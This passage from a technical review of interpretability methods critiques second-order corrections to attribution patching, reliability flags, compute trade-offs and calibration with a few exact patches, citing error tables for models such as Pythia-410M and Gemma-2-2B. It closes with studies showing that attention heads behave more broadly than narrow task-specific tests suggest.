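Zhang and Wang try to improve the estimate itself. The leading error of the score is half the second derivative of the metric along the path, so they subtract it:

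$$s_{\text{corrected}} = s - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a-b)^{\top}H\,(a-b)$$

The Hessian $H$ is too large to compute in full for a long vector, but the formula uses only its product with $a-b$. The first backward pass gives the gradient $g$. The researcher keeps the record of that computation, takes the dot product $g\cdot(a-b)$ with $a-b$ held fixed, and backpropagates again from this number. This gives $H(a-b)$, and its dot product with $a-b$ is the correction.

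This correction works well for typical heads. The median error fell from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 7.4% to 0.8% in Gemma-2-2B. The estimate for L4H11 rose from 0.174 to 0.404, which moved the head from 27th place to 12th, but it is still below the true effect of 0.765.

A parabola can also be a worse approximation than a straight line. Suppose a later head gives a position an attention weight of 0.9, and patching an earlier head lowers that position's logit by 8. The weight falls by 0.90, and the gradient predicts a reasonably close 0.72. Adding the second-order term predicts a fall of 3.02, which is impossible because a weight can't fall by more than its own value. The parabola overshoots because it keeps the sharp curvature of the starting point, while the true curve flattens.

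Zhang and Wang's multi-step version limits this problem by dividing the path into $K$ equal steps and recomputing the gradient and curvature at the start of each. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. In the earlier example, where the metric is $\tanh(3h)$ and the true effect is 0.995, one step gives 0.12 and five steps give 0.98.

The table shows the average error for the five most influential heads, relative to the range of effects over all heads. The last column gives the error from integrating the gradient along a separate path for each head.

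| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integration, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
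| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 32.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, using a single step more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches that are too large for a second-order expansion to approximate well. Using five steps brings the error below its original level.

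Five steps of the multi-step method and ten-point integration both take ten backward passes per head. Zhang and Wang found no significant difference between them on seven of nine tasks and a small advantage for the multi-step method on the other two. That result may depend on where the integration takes its gradients. Integration at $m$ midpoints has a leading error of $f'''/(24m^2)$, compared with $f'''/(6K^2)$ for the multi-step method with $K$ steps. With $m = 10$ and $K = 5$, the midpoint error is 16 times smaller. On the tanh example, ten midpoints give 0.995 and five second-order steps give 0.98.

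### An integral that should match the patch

The table's results on factual prompts are puzzling. When only one head's activation changes, its integrated gradient equals the effect of patching that head. Zhang and Wang make the same point in an appendix and treat the integral's accuracy as the best that any estimate could reach. Yet the integral still has an error of 32% to 64% when it is approximated with ten points.

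Other results make it unlikely that too few points caused this error. On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, the error was 18.5% with 35 points, slightly higher than with ten. On all three factual sets, the multi-step method and integration agree to within about half a percentage point, although they sample the path differently. Both could have missed the same sudden jump in the metric, but it seems more likely that both had nearly converged to something other than the effect that Zhang and Wang measured by patching.

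A mismatch between the two calculations would explain this. For example, they may have patched different token positions or used different replacement tokens, since the factual prompts use a random one. The appendices describe the set-up but do not explain the gap.

If there is a mismatch, the uncorrected errors on factual prompts overstate how badly a single gradient approximates patching, and they are weak evidence that factual recall is especially nonlinear. In Pythia-410M, replacing the single gradient with an apparently converged integral lowers the error only from 69% to 64%. A simple test is to integrate along one head's path with 10, 100 and 1,000 points and compare the results with $M(a) - M(b)$. If the results converge to a different number, the code has a mismatch that no correction to the score can fix.

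### Flagging unreliable scores

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to identify scores that need checking. Their reliability score compares the size of the correction with the size of the original estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\big|(a-b)^{\top}H\,(a-b)\big|}{2\,|s|}$$

Despite the measure's name, a high value means the estimate is unreliable. At 0.1, the correction would change the estimate by 10%. Above 1, as with L4H11 at 1.32, the correction could reverse the estimate's sign.

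Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. With a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 40% of all estimates. These included 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. Most of the score's mistakes seem to involve components with small effects. When the quarter of components with the smallest effects was excluded, the score separated good estimates from bad ones almost perfectly.

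The recommended threshold may not work the same way on other samples. The figures above imply that about 16% of the estimates had errors of more than half. In another analysis of the same model, the same threshold flagged only 7% of components. If 16% of the estimates in that analysis also had errors that large, the threshold must have missed more than half of these bad estimates.

Some large errors don't show up in the curvature at the head's actual output. In the earlier example of two equal attention logits, the linear estimate of the change in attention is four times too large, but $\tilde R$ is 0 because the second derivative of the softmax is zero at that point. $\tilde R$ is better at detecting errors from saturation. For $\tanh(3h)$ at $h = 1$, it is about 3, which correctly indicates a serious error even though the one-step correction recovers little of the effect.

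The proposed workflow computes attribution-patching scores for all heads, flags the doubtful ones, and corrects only those. On GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang report that this gives 97% of the benefit of correcting every head with 28% of the compute. But the numerator of $\tilde R$ is the correction, apart from its sign and the factor of one half. A researcher who has computed $\tilde R$ for every head can correct them all with one subtraction each, so correcting only the flagged heads saves almost no compute. The workflow saves compute only if the researcher applies a more compute-intensive method, such as the multi-step correction or patching, to the flagged heads.

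### Is a correction cheaper than a patch?

Patching one head gives its exact effect in one forward pass. Even if all heads share the first forward and backward pass, a separate Hessian-vector product for each head takes another backward pass, which Nanda estimates takes about as much compute as two forward passes. The five-step version takes five forward and ten backward passes per head, equivalent to about 25 forward passes. For a single flagged head, patching is more accurate and takes less compute.

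Zhang and Wang's answer is to process all heads at once. They add up the dot products $g_j\cdot(a_j-b_j)$ over all heads, backpropagate once from the sum, and read off each head's share. This takes very little time: attribution patching took 0.8 seconds per prompt in Pythia-410M, and the corrected version took 2.2 seconds. With $G_{ij}$ again standing for the second derivative with respect to the movements of heads $i$ and $j$, the batched estimate for head $i$ is

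$$s_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j G_{ij} = s_i - \tfrac{1}{2}G_{ii} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq i}G_{ij}$$

The correction for patching one head should contain only $G_{ii}$, the head's own curvature. The last sum contains the head's interactions with all the other heads, so including it turns the result into an estimate of the joint-path integral. For the cooperating pair $h_1h_2$, each head's score of 1 already equals its ablation effect, but the batched correction lowers it to 0.5.

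In their main text, Zhang and Wang define the correction using only the head's own curvature. Their large gains in accuracy suggest that they computed a separate product for each head, but their timings suggest that they batched the heads. The correction can be both that accurate and that fast only if the interactions between heads are small.

The later paper by Zhang and colleagues explains how to remove the interactions. The researcher multiplies each head's difference by +1 or −1 at random, computes the batched product, and averages the results over many random choices. The interactions cancel on average, but they add noise. The variance of this noise is the sum of the head's squared interactions divided by the number of products, so halving the noise takes four times as many products. If the noise from one product were 40 times a head's own curvature, for example, it would take $40^2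 = 1{,}600$ products to make it as small as the curvature. By comparison, patching every head in Llama-3.1-8B takes only 1,024 forward passes.

Zhang and Wang justify the correction partly by the amount of compute integration takes in large models. They estimate that integrating along a separate path for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 GPU-days per task. But ten-point integration takes about 30 times as much compute as patching, so by the same accounting patching every head would take about 20 GPU-hours. They needed the patching effects anyway to measure their method's errors.

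It therefore makes more sense to patch doubtful attention heads than to correct their scores. The batched product could still help choose which heads to patch. It adds one backward pass for the whole model, and a large value indicates strong curvature or strong interactions, either of which is a reason to look more closely.

### Local or downstream curvature?

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the response of later layers, not from the nonlinearity right next to the patched component. In their view, this is why the repairs in AtP* (the QK fix and GradDrop) and GIM are incomplete.

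The evidence comes from MLP neurons patched before the activation function $\varphi$. The curvature of the metric, $d^2M/dz^2$, differed from the curvature of the activation function, $\varphi''(z)$, by factors of 2 to 66, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Using $\varphi''(z)$ to correct the estimates produced errors above 750%.

However, this comparison leaves out a factor. Let $u = \varphi(z)$ be the neuron's output. By the chain rule,

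$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = \frac{dM}{du}\,\varphi''(z) + \frac{d^2M}{du^2}\,\varphi'(z)^2$$

The first term is the local contribution and the second is the downstream one. The local term includes $dM/du$, the sensitivity of the metric to the neuron's output. This sensitivity differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron, so $\varphi''(z)$ alone could correlate poorly with the total even if the later layers were linear. Leaving out $dM/du$ may also explain the 750% error, because without it the correction isn't in the same units as the metric.

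They also tested the claim more directly. Patching a neuron before or after its activation function has the same effect on the model, since the neuron's output is the same either way. Only the gradient estimate differs, because the estimate before the function also has to approximate the function itself. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% before the function and 6.2% after it, so most of the error for these neurons seems to be local.

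For the output of an attention head, the claim is true almost by definition, because the layer adds the output to the residual stream and any nonlinearity must come later. Repairs to particular nonlinearities can still help. In Pythia-410M, the second-order correction reduced the median head error from 4.4% to 1.0%. Zhang and Wang's versions of AtP* and GIM also lowered it by a third or more, which would be unlikely if later softmaxes contributed little to the error.

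A second-order correction accounts for every later nonlinearity, but only approximately. In the earlier example of saturated attention, the weight falls by 0.88, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.02 and the second-order estimate is only 0.10. The QK fix calculates this fall exactly, but it applies only to queries and keys.

### Learning the errors from a few patches

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues introduce in the later paper, uses a few exact patches to estimate the errors of the remaining scores and needs no second derivatives.

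On a single prompt, the method sorts the components into eight equal groups by the size of their scores and patches a few from each. It adds the median difference between the measured effects and the scores to the score of every unpatched component, then uses the rest of its compute to verify the highest scores. With 256 patches per layer on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with verification alone for the same time. It also had a lower error than the second-order corrections and single-neuron integration at the settings Zhang and colleagues tested.

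The sample has to represent typical components. When Zhang and colleagues instead estimated the shift from the components with the highest scores, the error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-9B. The method adds the same number to every unpatched score, so it can't change their order from most positive to most negative. It makes the estimates more accurate overall but wouldn't identify an underrated head such as L4H11.

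The version for many prompts can, because it learns a separate correction for each head. If a head's score is 0.3 too low on average on the calibration prompts, the method adds 0.3 to that head's average score on new prompts, without patching the head again. On factual prompts in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the error of the average scores by 75% to 79%, although the calibration patches covered only 13% to 18% of the heads.

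On the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias. During calibration, they patched each prompt's highest-scoring heads, so they measured many heads only on prompts where those heads scored unusually high. A head's error on those prompts may not match its error on the rest. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the head's true average error and is less than twice the size of that error.

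The calibration also takes many patches. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues estimate that it would take 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much compute as the calibration used. For shorter analyses, they found that verification was a better use of the same compute. They also found that the corrected averages did not clearly identify more of the most influential heads.

### What a measured effect establishes

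Verification measures how much the metric changes on the chosen prompts when a researcher replaces one head's output with the baseline value. It doesn't establish which heads carry out a task together or what any of them does on other prompts.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, looked for heads that help a model answer questions about a long text when it has to infer the answer from the text's meaning. They scored heads by how strongly their outputs pointed towards the right answer. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 heads together reduced the model's score from 0.401 to zero but didn't affect its arithmetic or its recall of facts from training. However, only two of their top ten heads were also in the top ten by single-head patching. They conclude that the heads matter as a group and that many may not be essential individually.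 Their tests on unrelated tasks also provide evidence about the heads' function that patching on one task can't provide.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a narrow task can give the wrong idea of what a head does. They built a tool at Anthropic for viewing a head's behaviour over a broad sample of text, and used it on heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, including two from earlier studies of specific tasks. They report that a head's behaviour on broad data "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests".

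One head was known for helping the model track the width of a line of text. It attends from each line break to the previous one. On broad data, it also connects the pieces of long words that the tokenizer has split, and the two tokens of a year such as 1776. These behaviours appear unrelated. Patching the head on prompts about line breaks could correctly show that it matters there, but "line-width head" would describe only one of its three behaviours.

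Another head was known for selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly were of this kind. It seemed to find whatever content the model had marked as relevant and was about to output, for instance in a dialogue or a sentiment-classification task. Luger and colleagues think this may be a single general behaviour, but they looked at only a handful of examples and could not describe it precisely enough to test.

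Even a successful prediction can describe only part of what a head does. A third head was tested on sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of cases, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. But in ordinary text, some of the examples that activated this head had no odd one out, and others had nothing to do with places.
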